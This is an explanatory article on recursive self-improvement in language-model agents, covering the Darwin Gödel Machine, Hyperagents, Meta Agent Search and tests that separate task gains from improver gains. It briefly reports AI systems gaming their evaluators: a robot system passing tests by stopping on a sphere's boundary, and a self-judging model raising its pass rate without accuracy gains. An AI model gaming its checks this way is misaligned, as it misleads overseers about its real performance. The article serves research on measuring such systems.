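# Whether current AI agents improve their own improvement procedure or only their task performance

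## Three kinds of gain in a self-improvement loop

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system changes itself, or builds a successor, in ways that make it better at making further changes. The idea dates from the 1960s. Since about 2023, researchers have built many systems that carry out part of this process. These programs, based on language models, rewrite their own instructions, code or training data and afterwards score higher on tests of programming, mathematics or other skills. Higher scores show that a system has become better at its tasks, but they don't show whether it has become better at producing improvements. Predictions of runaway AI progress depend on that second kind of gain.

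In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), Roman Yampolskiy distinguished ordinary self-improvement, which was already common in software, from the recursive kind, in which a system becomes "better at getting better". He knew of no working program of the recursive kind. Several systems built since then are candidates, but most change some of their own parts and leave others as people wrote them, so judging whether they qualify requires first checking which parts they change.

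### The parts of the loop

The systems are agents, meaning language models combined with programs that let them act. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the trained numerical weights of the base model and Σ is the scaffold around it, meaning its prompts, memory, tools and control flow. A base model alone only takes in and returns text. The scaffold passes it files and error messages, runs the commands it writes and feeds back the results until the job is done. Most self-improvement experiments freeze θ and edit Σ, since rewriting a few files is fast and easy to undo, while training a model is slow and expensive.

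The task agent does the tasks on which the system is scored. The improver, which some papers call the meta agent, proposes changes to a solution, to a task agent or to itself. The two can be separate programs or one program that does both jobs in turn.

An evaluator then decides what happens to each change. It may be software tests, a proof checker, a second model or a human rater. The word "improvement" has no meaning without an evaluator, and *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines a better version as one that some evaluator rates as better. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers it surveys use a fixed evaluator outside the system being improved. Many systems also keep an archive of earlier agents and their scores, and start later versions from it.

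### One round of a coding agent

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a loop that contains all of these parts. It begins with a single coding agent whose base model is Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The scaffold gives the agent one tool for running shell commands and another for viewing and editing files. The editing tool can only display or replace whole files.

Each round, the system chooses a parent from the archive, which at first holds only this agent. It reads the logs of the parent's attempts at a benchmark of programming tasks and proposes one new feature. In the published experiments, these features included an editing tool that shows selected lines and replaces a chosen piece of text. The parent receives the proposal as an ordinary programming task on its own code, and the modified copy becomes the child.

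The system then tests the child on 10 tasks, mainly to check that it can still edit code, and on 50 more if it passes. The strongest children attempt 200 tasks in total. The system discards any child that doesn't run or can no longer edit code. It archives the rest, including those that score below their parent, because a weak agent sometimes has strong descendants. It then picks the next parent at random, favoring agents with higher scores and fewer children.

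| Part | In this system | Can a round change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, weights frozen | No |
| Scaffold | The agent's own Python code, with its prompts and tools | Yes |
| Task agent | The model and scaffold, working on benchmark tasks | Yes, through the scaffold |
| Improver | The same agent, working on its own code | In part |
| Evaluator | The benchmark and its scoring | No |
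| Archive | Earlier agents and their scores | Contents yes, rules no |

The entry for the improver reads "in part" because improving the agent takes two steps, and only the second can get better from round to round. The first step turns failure logs into an assignment, using a procedure that people wrote and that no round can edit, as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues pointed out in *Hyperagents* (2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers. In the second step, the agent writes the code for the change, so a child with better tools can use them in the next round.

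### Task gain, improver gain and recursive gain

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original agent A fixes 20 of 100 bugs and its child B, which has the finer editing tool, fixes 30. This is a task gain, or first-order gain, because the system does its tasks better.

Testing whether B is also a better improver means measuring the agents it designs rather than its own bug-fixing. In this test, A and B start from the same plain agent with the same budget, and each gets ten attempts to design a better bug-fixer. If A's best design fixes 32 bugs and B's best fixes 40, B shows an improver gain. If both best designs fix 32, B is only a better bug-fixer. Both must start from the same agent because, if B started from a copy of itself, its designs would inherit the finer editing tool and beat A's even if B were no better than A at design.

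A recursive gain is one level higher. To test for it, A and B each revise the same improver on equal budgets, and the two revised improvers then design bug-fixers under equal conditions. B shows a recursive gain if the improver it revised produces the better bug-fixers. B could show an improver gain without a recursive gain. For example, its whole advantage might be that it writes good editing tools, which help any bug-fixer. An improver may be held back by something else, such as misreading why its last ten designs scored badly, which better editing tools would not fix.

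*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a paper about robots, expresses much the same distinctions in symbols. Let J(L) be the test score of a learner L. Behavioral improvement, the paper's term for a task gain, means J(L′) > J(L). A procedure P turns one learner into another. Its score is that of the learner it produces from a common starting learner L₀ with matched resources, so J(P) = J(P(L₀)). An improved procedure P′ has J(P′) > J(P), which corresponds to an improver gain. An improver I takes a record of past failures F and returns a procedure I(F). One of the paper's two conditions for recursion is that, given the same record, I returns a better procedure with one state of acquired knowledge, K₁, than with another, K₀, so that J(I^K₁(F)) > J(I^K₀(F)). In the bug-fixing example, L is the bug-fixer, P is the designer of bug-fixers and I is the designer of those designers.

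The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on task gains bringing improver gains with them. Because editing one's own code is a coding task, Zhang and colleagues treat a higher coding score as a sign of a greater ability to self-modify, and they call this a key assumption. It is plausible for the finer editing tool, which works on any file, but much less so for a prompt tuned to the way one benchmark runs its tests. The assumption fails in an example from the *Hyperagents* paper, where an agent that learns to write better poetry has no reason to become better at modifying its own code.

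Even within coding, there are signs that an agent's benchmark score doesn't match its potential for self-improvement. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a successor system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, whose designers identified this mismatch and therefore judged agents by the performance of their descendants. An improver may also get better at designing agents without fixing more bugs itself, for example by keeping careful notes on failed edits.

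A system's ability to edit its improver doesn't show that the edits make it better at improving itself. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) reports a distinction from Duan and colleagues between structural and effective recursion. Recursion is structural when an inherited revision controls a later round of improvement. It is effective when an independent assessment finds that the revision produces better successors on a comparable budget. The Darwin Gödel Machine is structurally recursive by design, because each child's tools carry out the next edit, but whether its recursion is effective has to be measured.

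### Why the later kinds of gain matter

The statistician I. J. Good made this question important with an argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

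Good's definition describes a machine that is better than people at everything, including design, so he didn't need to show that skill at other tasks carries over to design. That does need to be shown for a system that has only become better at fixing bugs. Yampolskiy notes that the philosopher David Chalmers, in a later version of the argument, made the premise explicit as the "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design the next generation. In the terms used here, the thesis is that task gains bring proportionate improver gains. Nathan Lambert, who writes about how developers train language models, doubts in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) that this holds for current models. He calls it "a big leap" from models improving at some things to models improving at building themselves.

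*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay from the research organization Forethought, spells out a step that Good left implicit. The first machine builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better at AI research than the one before. If a machine designs excellent successors that are no better at design than it is, the generations after them will be no better than they are. The chain therefore needs recursive gains, but it does not need a single program that rewrites its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reads Good as describing a feedback process in technology, one that could run through a whole laboratory of researchers, AI agents and automated tests.

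Good did not say how a machine's work would affect the machine itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky explained this with two assignments in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a December 2008 essay from a debate about the future of AI. In the first, an AI is asked to write a chess program. It applies its existing knowledge and algorithms to produce the program, and the AI itself stays the same. In the second, it is asked for a better way of storing and retrieving memories than some algorithm X. If the AI uses X for its own memory, it can install the new algorithm in itself and approach every later problem, including the next redesign, with a better memory.

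*Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, a companion essay, contrasts self-improvement with optimization that has a "protected" level. Natural selection produced brains, which barely altered natural selection, and people invented science, which has not rewired the brain. In both cases, innovations accumulate while the process that generates them stays nearly constant. By this standard, most current agents still have a large protected level, because the frozen base model does much of the reasoning in every round but is never updated.

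Yudkowsky did not hold that closing the loop guarantees progress. An optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can process its own source code, but it speeds up once and then stops improving. For a similar case, Yampolskiy gives illustrative figures of perhaps 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second, and soon nothing. The new compiler runs faster but applies the same optimizations as the old one, so another pass has little left to remove. Yudkowsky's other example is EURISKO, a program of the early 1980s that could rewrite its own rules of thumb, including the rules for changing rules. It made some useful modifications to itself and then stalled. Its successes also depended heavily on its user, who, according to Ren and colleagues, interpreted its output and pruned unproductive rules by hand. A real recursive gain can therefore be followed by a smaller one or by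 none, and whether such gains compound is a separate question.

### From proof to benchmark score

*Gödel Machines* (Jürgen Schmidhuber, 2003) gives the most rigorous design for a machine that improves its own improver. The machine starts with a problem solver, possibly a poor one, and a proof searcher. It also has axioms describing its hardware, its initial code, known facts about its environment, and a utility function that defines success and accounts for computing time. The searcher looks for a rewrite of the code and a proof that making the rewrite now yields higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is. When it finds both, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher. Leaving the code as it is would let the search continue, so the proof must take into account any better rewrites the machine might find later. This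 keeps the machine from simply accepting the first small improvement it finds. However, it must ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove, however large.

Requiring proof that a rewrite will help is impractical for agents built on language models. An additional testing tool might help one agent and confuse another, and nobody knows how to prove in advance which will happen. Zhang and colleagues' Darwin Gödel Machine still rewrites itself, but it judges each change by running the new agent on a benchmark instead of requiring a proof. Other current systems do much the same with their own scores. Besides giving up certainty, this approach narrows what counts as an improvement. Schmidhuber's proof concerns all of the machine's expected future success, so a rewrite that only made later rewrites better could qualify, whereas a benchmark score covers only the tasks in the benchmark. An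 edit that makes an agent better at improving itself but no better at fixing bugs doesn't raise the score in that round, while a trick that works only on the benchmark raises it as much as a real advance in programming skill.

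## How to test whether the improver got better

A rising benchmark curve cannot show that an improver has got better, because an improver that never changes can also produce one. Suppose a fixed improver writes bug-fixing agents whose true scores are equally likely to be anywhere from 20% to 40%. On average, the best agent so far scores 30% after one attempt, 36% after four and 38% after nine. Each new best agent really is better at fixing bugs, but the improver's ninth agent is no better on average than its first.

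Most systems start new attempts from earlier successes, which makes the curve even harder to interpret. Gains can grow under a fixed improver if it happens to reach agents that are easier to improve, and can shrink under an improver that is getting better as its agents approach the maximum score. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) gives an example with two agents that both score zero. Any improver adds 0.1 to the first agent's score and 0.8 to the second's. If the early improver works on the first agent and the later improver on the second, the later improver looks better by 0.7, although the two improvers are equally good.

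The diagonal problem is that a run pairs each version of the improver with only one version of the task agent. In a table with a row for each version of the improver and a column for each version of the agent, the run fills only the diagonal, which has the old improver with the old agent and the new improver with the new agent. If each version of the agent always comes with the same improver, repeating the loop fills the same cells. Filling the others requires a different experiment, one that runs the old improver with the new agent and the new improver with the old agent.

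### Improvement@k

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues introduced a score for improvers, improvement@k or imp@k. An improver M receives a starting task agent A and makes k new agents, building on A or on agents it made earlier in the same test. Let A* be the new agent with the highest score on validation tasks, a set reserved for choosing among agents. If S is the score on a separate set of test tasks, then

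imp@k(M, A) = S(A*) − S(A).

Choosing A* by its test score would favor agents that were lucky on the test, so A* is chosen on different tasks from those used in the final measurement. The result also depends on the type of task and on the search procedure around M, which must be the same for any two improvers being compared.

A single value of imp@k describes one improver. The improver gain is the difference between two values, imp@k(M₁, A) − imp@k(M₀, A), where M₀ is the old improver and M₁ the new one. Each improver M stays fixed while it is measured. Even if M edits the improver's code in one of the new agents, the original M still makes the next agent. This isolates M's skill at making task agents, but it also means imp@k cannot show a recursive gain, because M's revisions to the improver are never used.

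The measure also counts every point of improvement equally, although Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a rise from 0.7 to 0.8 is usually harder to achieve than a rise from 0.0 to 0.1. It is therefore hard to compare the imp@k values of two improvers that started from different agents.

### Swapping the improver and the starting agent

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an old improver raises a task agent's score from 20% to 30% on a budget of 50 new agents. The loop keeps running and eventually produces an evolved improver and a new task agent that scores 35%. On the same budget, the evolved improver raises the new agent's score to 55%. The evolved improver added 20 points and the old one added 10, but they started with different agents.

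Researchers can test the evolved improver by giving it the old agent, which scores 20%, and the same budget the old improver had. The old improver raised that agent's score by 10 points, to 30%. If the evolved improver raises it by 22 points, to 42%, it has added 12 points more than the old one did. If it reaches only 30%, it is no better than the old improver from that starting point. A four-way swap also gives the new agent to the old improver, so that each improver runs on each agent.

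| Improver | Starting agent | Final score if the improver got better | Final score if it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old, 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Evolved | Old, 20% | 42% | 30% |
| Old | New, 35% | 45% | 55% |
| Evolved | New, 35% | 55% | 55% |

An ordinary run produces only the top and bottom rows, which are the same whether or not the improver got better. The middle rows differ between the two cases. In the right-hand column, the old improver also raises the new agent to 55%, so the extra gain came from the new agent being easier to improve. The evolved improver could also outperform the old one only when starting from the new agent, in which case its advantage would depend on features of the agents it had evolved with.

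*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends testing both improvers on several starting learners. It distinguishes two versions of the test. In one, both improvers receive the same record of past attempts, which shows how well each uses experience. In the other, each collects its own record within the same limits, so an improver that runs more informative experiments gets credit for them.

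Zhang and colleagues ran a four-way swap for the November 2026 version of *Hyperagents*. They deleted either the improver edits or the task-agent edits from the series of code edits that had produced each evolved system. This gave them evolved task agents with the original improver, and evolved improvers with the original task agent. On a new type of task, the evolved improver accounted for nearly all the benefit. An earlier version of the experiment had moved both parts together, so the researchers could not tell which one produced the benefit.

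Few studies compare an earlier and a later improver from identical starting points on equal budgets. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that described their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of the 26 that claimed a better improver, only four made this comparison. Three more used identical starting points but did not state that the budgets were equal.

Seven others compared a run in which the improver could change with a run in which it stayed fixed. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* recommends this kind of control because it shows whether extra search alone explains the final score. The comparison does not show that the last improver is better than the first, because the two runs soon work on different agents. One early edit to the improver might lead its run to a promising design, and the improver at the end of that run could still be no better than the original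 if both started from the same agent.

### The test for recursive gain

In a test for recursive gain, the old and the evolved improver each rewrite a copy of the same improver. The two rewritten copies can then be scored with imp@k. Both improvers need equal budgets and the same records of past failures.

In the invented example, the evolved improver lifted a 20% agent to 42%. To test whether it is also better at improving improvers, the old and evolved improvers can each rewrite a copy of the evolved improver, and each rewritten copy can then improve the same 20% agent. If the copy the old improver rewrote lifts the agent to 43% and the copy the evolved improver rewrote lifts it to 48%, the evolved improver is better at improving improvers, which is a recursive gain. If both copies lift it to 43%, the evolved improver is better at designing task agents but no better at improving improvers.

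Winning this comparison is not quite enough. If the old improver damaged its copy, so that it reached only 40%, the evolved improver could win by leaving its own copy unchanged at 42%. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* closes this gap with the second of its two conditions for recursion. Let I be an improver that has already acquired knowledge K₁ from earlier repairs, and let K₀ be its knowledge before them. Let ρ_K(I, H) be the improver that results from revising I with knowledge K and a set of repair records H. On new failures F, the condition is

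J(ρ_K₁(I, H)(F)) > max{J(I(F)), J(ρ_K₀(I, H)(F))},

where J is the test score of the learner that results. The revised improver must therefore beat its own parent as well as a version made without the acquired knowledge. Researchers can withhold that knowledge easily if it sits in a memory file, in code or in prompts. If training has spread it through a model's weights, they need another kind of control.

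The test takes a lot of computation because it runs one search inside another. Suppose each of the two improvers being compared gets ten attempts at a rewrite, and each rewritten improver makes 50 task agents. One run of the comparison then needs 1,000 task agents. Zhang and colleagues estimate that making 100 agents uses about 33 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Making 1,000 would therefore use about 330 million tokens before any testing, and a reliable result needs several runs.

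Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, came close to this design with what they call an ignition test. Their research agents repeatedly edit code to raise a score, so they are improvers. The researchers compared an agent from a self-improvement run with the human-designed agent that had driven that run. Each rewrote the same research agent in three runs of 50 steps. The average final scores were 0.780 and 0.782, and the researchers called the result inconclusive. With three runs per agent, the test could have missed a modest difference in either direction.

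### False signs of a better improver

Even a comparison from a common start can mislead if the improvers differ in more than their methods, or if the score is unreliable.

An improver can raise its imp@k by using more compute. If it learns to draft ten designs and submit the best one, its score will rise, because imp@k counts the agents it submits and not the tokens it uses. In *Hyperagents*, the improver can change its number of model calls and retries, within a time limit for each round. Srikanth and colleagues instead give every research agent the same dollar budget for each task, covering both its tokens and the cost of running its code. The result can depend on whether a comparison matches dollars or attempts. Their best agent uses much shorter prompts than the original, so it can make more attempts for the same money. That is a real gain per dollar, but a comparison with equal numbers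 of attempts would not count the extra ones. Chen and colleagues recommend that researchers state which quantity they matched. Only 37% of the 90 studies in their sample compared their loop with an alternative that had an equal budget.

A newer, stronger base model can write better agents with the same scaffold, so both improvers in a swap test need to run on the same model. Zhang and colleagues controlled for this in their coding experiment by using the same models as the earlier Darwin Gödel Machine, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the improver. For their other tasks, they gave the improver the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Comparisons of scores across papers can rarely control for the model. The exception to using the same model is a system that trains its own next model, because the new model is then one of the system's changes and belongs in the comparison.

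Chen and colleagues calculate how many changes a loop would accept if no change affected the true score and the loop accepted every proposal that beat the current record. If the measurement errors are random and independent, the second score has a 1/2 chance of being the highest so far, the third a 1/3 chance, and so on. After N proposals, the expected number of accepted changes is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N+1), or about 4.2 for 99 proposals.

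If the errors also follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the final recorded score is on average 2.51σ above the first. For an agent that solves 30% of tasks, σ is about 6.5 percentage points on a 50-task test. Ninety-nine useless edits would therefore seem to raise its score by about 16 points.

Actual loops often reuse the same test tasks, so the errors of similar agents rise and fall together, and the calculation is a reference point rather than a prediction. Chen and colleagues cite a case where the effect did occur. The developers of a system called Athanor retested 23 of its best candidates, and 19 of them had a first score higher than the average of their later ones. A final test on tasks that weren't used to choose the winner guards against this error.

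**A starting score near zero can inflate the measured improvement.** The initial agent in *Hyperagents* scored 0.0 at predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, because its answers were not in the required format. Zhang and colleagues describe this as an interface failure, not a sign that the base model cannot judge papers. The task has only two possible answers, so random guesses in the right format would score about 0.5. An improver could therefore achieve an imp@k of about 0.5 by fixing the format, without making the agent better at judging papers.

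An improver that finds and fixes the fault is still better in that respect than one that does not, but the size of the gain is weak evidence of how it would handle a subtler problem. The comparison would be more informative if both improvers started from an agent whose output already had the right format.

A system can appear to improve by gaming its evaluator. Chen and colleagues describe a robot system that kept accepting new skills because they passed its tests, yet it never completed its target task in 123 rounds. One test used a spherical boundary to decide whether the robot had reached its target, and the agent learned to stop exactly on the sphere's surface. In another experiment, a model judged its own answers during training. The share of answers it passed rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy against a hidden answer key stayed at 0.20.

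Judges built on models from other companies or model families also accepted many of those wrong answers, so new test questions are not enough if the final grader makes the same kinds of mistakes. Chen and colleagues use a coefficient λ for how much the final grader shares the bias of the judge that guided the loop. On average, the measured gain exceeds the true gain by λ times the increase in that bias between the first system and the last. λ is 1 if the same judge does both jobs in the same way, and 0 if the final grader's errors are unrelated to the judge's bias. With a high λ, an improver that had only learned to design agents that exploit the judge's bias would pass a swap test.

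### Published criteria for recursive improvement

Researchers disagree about whether a system must pass such a comparison to count as recursive. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, a paper from June, set four conditions for what they call recursive self-design:

- The AI system has code, prompts, tools or other parts that are open to inspection and change.
- An AI-driven process proposes the changes.
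- Performance on an external task influences which versions survive.
- Surviving versions can serve as the starting point for later rounds.

They judge that the Darwin Gödel Machine fully meets all four, and that STOP, an earlier system that applies a code-improving program to itself, only partly meets some of them.

In their October 2026 survey *Who Improves the Robot?*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues count a robot as recursively self-improving only if its improvement procedure gets measurably better. The robot must be able to revise that procedure and carry the revisions into later rounds. The gains must depend on changes that draw on what happened when the robot acted, in the real world or in a physics simulator. Each revised procedure must also produce a higher-scoring robot than the previous procedure does when both start with the same robot, experience and budget. An evaluator outside the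 system does the scoring, and the gain must extend to tasks that require a different sequence of skills. The researchers found no system in the literature they surveyed that met this definition.

The two sets of criteria lead to different conclusions about the invented example. If the evolved improver lifts the old agent only to 30%, the loop can still meet all four of Li and colleagues' conditions, since its agents have improved and later rounds build on them, but it would not meet Zhou and colleagues' criteria. Li and colleagues' conditions suit their question of whether AI can modify the designs that determine later performance, but not the argument for an intelligence explosion, which depends on later improvers being better than earlier ones.

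Zhou and colleagues' definition requires every revised procedure to beat the one before it, so a single bad revision disqualifies a system, even if the next revision more than makes up for it. They judge each procedure by the robots it produces, so their definition requires a series of improver gains but does not separately test for recursive gain. The second condition in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* does test for recursive gain.

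There is also disagreement about which starting point to measure improvement from. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) measures each new improvement relative to the system that produces it. By its definition, a recursive gain occurs when a successor can make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. A swap test could show that an evolved improver is better at improving an agent that scores 20%, when the next step in a real chain of improvements is to improve one that scores 42%. Measuring from the current system tests that next step, but it mixes the improver's skill with the difficulty of the remaining work, which the swap test was designed to separate.

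Phil Schmid, who writes about AI agents, argues in a blog post titled *Recursive Self-Improvement* that a recursive system must also make its own evaluator stricter without becoming able to cheat it. This makes improvement hard to measure, because scores from different evaluators are not on the same scale, and higher scores may reflect only a change in the standard. Chen and colleagues found that 14 of their 90 studies let the system change its own evaluator, rubric or tests, and that eight of these reported no fixed outside reference. Zhou and colleagues' framework lets a robot revise its own rule for accepting changes, but an evaluator that the robot can neither read nor modify decides whether the new rule is better.

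## Meta Agent Search: a fixed improver that designs new agents

Meta Agent Search is a program in which one language model designs agents for another model to run. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) presented it as an alternative to designing agents by hand. Its improver writes complete agents in code, which gives it far more freedom than earlier systems that only reworded prompts. The search cannot change the improver itself.

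### The search loop

Hu and colleagues gave the improver a framework of fewer than 100 lines of Python, with functions for sending a prompt to a model and formatting the reply. To define an agent, the improver only has to write one function, `forward`, which takes a question and returns an answer. In between, the function can call the model many times, give each call a different role, or have several calls vote. The search runs as follows:

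1. The researchers seed the archive with known designs. One tells the model to reason step by step before answering, another makes it criticize and revise its answer, and a third sets up a debate between several copies of it.
2. The improver reads the whole archive, including each agent's code and score, and proposes a new design. Its instructions ask for high scores and for "interestingly new agents". It writes out its reasoning, a name for the agent and the code of the `forward` function.
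3. The improver reviews its proposal twice. In the first review it compares the design with the archive, looks for mistakes and suggests refinements. In the second it checks the code against a list of common errors that the researchers wrote.
4. The program runs the agent on validation questions. If the code crashes, the improver reads the error message and attempts a repair, up to five times.
5. The program adds the agent and its score to the archive, even if the score is low, and starts the next round.

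### Results in 2024

Hu and colleagues first tried the search on puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second. They used only puzzles with grids of up to five by five cells, 20 for validation and 60 for testing. GPT-4o was the improver, and the cheaper GPT-3.5 ran the agents. After 25 rounds, the best agent solved 13.7% of the test puzzles, against 8.0% for the best hand-designed agent. The researchers picked that agent by its test accuracy, so luck probably accounts for part of its lead.

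The best agent combined ideas from several earlier ones. In round 3, the improver wrote an agent that drafted several answers, refined them and combined the best, and later designs built on this pattern. The improver introduced varied feedback on the drafts in round 5, expert reviewers for qualities such as efficiency and simplicity in round 11, and simulated comments from a human reader in round 12. These ideas did not bring high scores when they first appeared, but the best agent used all of them. It drafts five programs for each puzzle and drops those that fail every example. It then collects human-style comments and three expert reviews, revises each remaining program three times, and bases its final answer on the best three.

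Its code also scrambles the feedback that the revising step receives. To remove repetition, it splits the feedback into single words and keeps one copy of each, in no particular order. The improver was unlikely to detect this flaw because the archive recorded scores, not what agents did on each puzzle. Hu and colleagues listed access to detailed logs as future work.

Hu and colleagues also ran separate 30-round searches on four question-answering benchmarks. On DROP, a reading comprehension test, the best agent from the search had an F1 score of 79.4, 13.6 points above the best hand-designed agent's 65.8. F1 measures the overlap between an agent's answer and the correct one. On MGSM, a set of school math problems in several languages, accuracy rose by 14.4 points, from 39.0% to 53.4%. The gains were smaller on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, and GPQA, a test of more specialized knowledge.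 They were 3.7 and 3.0 points, within the margin of error. Hu and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge these questions required, which a better scaffold could not supply.

The math agents also performed well on problems that were not used in the search. The best of them beat the hand-designed agents by 25.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, and by 13.2 points on GSM-Hard, a version with larger numbers. Changing the base model gave mixed results. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one ARC agent from the search solved 48.3% of the puzzles, compared with 39.3% for the best hand-designed agent. The agent that had done best with GPT-3.5 solved only 38.7% with Claude, which suggests that its elaborate feedback mostly made up for GPT-3.5's weaknesses.

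### Why these are task gains

All of these results compare one task agent with another. The improver had the same model, instructions and review procedure in the last round as in the first. It designed an agent that used a panel of expert reviewers, but it didn't gain such a panel to review its own designs. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, a child agent with a better editing tool uses that tool to make the next edit.

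The transfer results also show only task gains, because Hu and colleagues tested the finished agents on new problems, not the improver. A transfer test of the improver would measure whether a search on math made it better at designing agents for reading. Its model and instructions didn't change during the search, so only the archive could have made a difference. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues use the Meta Agent Search approach, with its fixed improver, as a baseline.

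### Whether a growing archive improves the improver

The archive arguably changes the improver, because memory is part of an agent's scaffold and the archive works as the improver's memory. By round 25, GPT-4o can read up to 24 designs that did not exist in round 1, each with a score, and might learn from them which ideas work. Hu and colleagues describe the search as a way of "learning to learn" from examples in a prompt, and the way it combined ideas from rounds 5, 11 and 12 looks like learning.

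An archive of earlier agents can raise later scores without making the improver better at design. If the archive contains an agent that scores 50%, the improver can reach 50% by copying it. The archive then provides a better starting point, but the improver itself gets better only if information in the archive helps it make larger improvements to the same starting agent.

*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2025) tested whether the archive helps. It compared three versions of the search that differed only in what the improver could read. The first showed the improver every past design, as in the original system. The second showed only the seven starting agents, so the improver was the same in round 30 as in round 1. The third showed the seven best agents so far. The models were again GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, and each version ran three times for 30 rounds.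 The table gives the average test scores of the agents that did best in training.

| Benchmark | Best starting agent | Improver sees all past designs | Improver sees only starting agents | Improver sees best seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| MGSM | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| GPQA | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

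The improver's best agent scored higher on all four benchmarks when the improver used none of its earlier designs than when it read the full archive of them. Typical designs were also worse with the archive. The top 15 agents of a run averaged 44.0 in training with it and 51.2 without it. In this setup, then, the archive didn't help as a source of lessons or as a stock of agents to copy.

El and colleagues conclude that selecting the best designs makes the archive useful. Selection did better than using the full archive, mostly because of a large difference on MGSM. Compared with ignoring past designs, it raised training scores slightly but not the average test score. With three runs per version, differences of a point or two could easily be due to chance.

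These runs also cast doubt on the size of the original gains. With the full archive, El and colleagues improved on the best starting agent by 2.8 points on MGSM and 7.1 on DROP, compared with the 14.4 and 13.6 that Hu and colleagues had reported. The margins of error in the 2024 paper account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between searches. One experiment in that paper also suggests that earlier designs can hinder the search. Starting from an empty archive, the search reached 67.5% on MGSM, compared with 53.4% from the usual seeds. Hu and colleagues suspect that the seeds had narrowed the range of ideas. On the other three benchmarks, the seeded search scored 1 to 6 points higher.

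The archive is also meant to keep the improver from repeating itself, since each proposal has to differ from earlier ones. El and colleagues checked this by comparing which questions each agent answered correctly, and found that agents with different designs often succeeded on the same ones. Agents from the full-archive runs overlapped least, but they were also the weakest, and the measure rates agents as dissimilar when they fail often. For each version, about 95% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of its 90 agents, with little difference between versions. That figure overstates the agents' ability, because MMLU and GPQA are multiple-choice tests, and with 90 agents answering each question, some can be right by guessing.

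An archive of code and scores, like the one in Meta Agent Search, leaves out much of what an improver needs to work out why a design failed. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) also uses a fixed improver, but gives it full run logs. The improver is a coding agent that searches a folder holding the code, scores and logs of every earlier candidate, and opens only the files it selects. On a text classification task, its designs had a median accuracy of 50.0%. The median fell to 34.6% when the researchers withheld the logs, and adding written summaries in their place raised it only to 34.9%.

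Logs alone are not always enough, though. *ADIAS* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a list of recurring failures, with the evidence for each, the fixes tried and their results. Replacing this list with a raw archive of agents, logs and failure reports lowered the average score on three interactive benchmarks from 88.8 to 52.7. In a crafting game, the improver with the raw archive kept rewriting prompts and never found that its agents were typing "get quartz" where the game required "get 1 quartz".

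An archive can therefore help make an improver good, but the large gains in these two systems came when people changed what the archive contained and how it was organized. None of the three studies tested the same starting agent with both an early and a late archive, which would show whether filling an archive improves the improver.

### Whether the search pays for its cost

A single search cost Hu and colleagues about $500 for ARC and $300 for each of the other benchmarks, mostly for running the candidate agents. El and colleagues asked how many questions a designed agent must answer before it becomes cheaper per correct answer than a hand-designed one. If C₀ is the cost of the search, c the cost of running the agent on one question and p its accuracy, then after n questions each correct answer has cost

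(C₀ + nc) / (np).

As the agent is used more, the search cost per use shrinks and this figure approaches c/p. A hand-designed agent has no search cost, so its figure is always c/p. If an agent found by the search costs twice as much to run as a hand-designed one but is right only 1.3 times as often, no amount of use will recover the cost of the search.

El and colleagues found a break-even point in only two cases, on DROP and MMLU, at about 15,000 questions each. Both used the version that ignored past designs. The original version, which reads the full archive, didn't break even on any benchmark. Its cost of designing an agent also rose steadily each round as the archive lengthened the prompt, whereas compounding would require gains to become larger or cheaper. The calculation suits tasks with answers that are easy to check, where a mistake means little more than having to try again.

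Newer searches with fixed improvers should also be compared with simply trying each task several times. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches with the same budget on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. When neither had access to the tests that define success, the search for a better scaffold averaged 67.4% across three models. With the original scaffold, a single attempt scored 68.2%, and making five attempts and letting the model pick one scored 72.3%.

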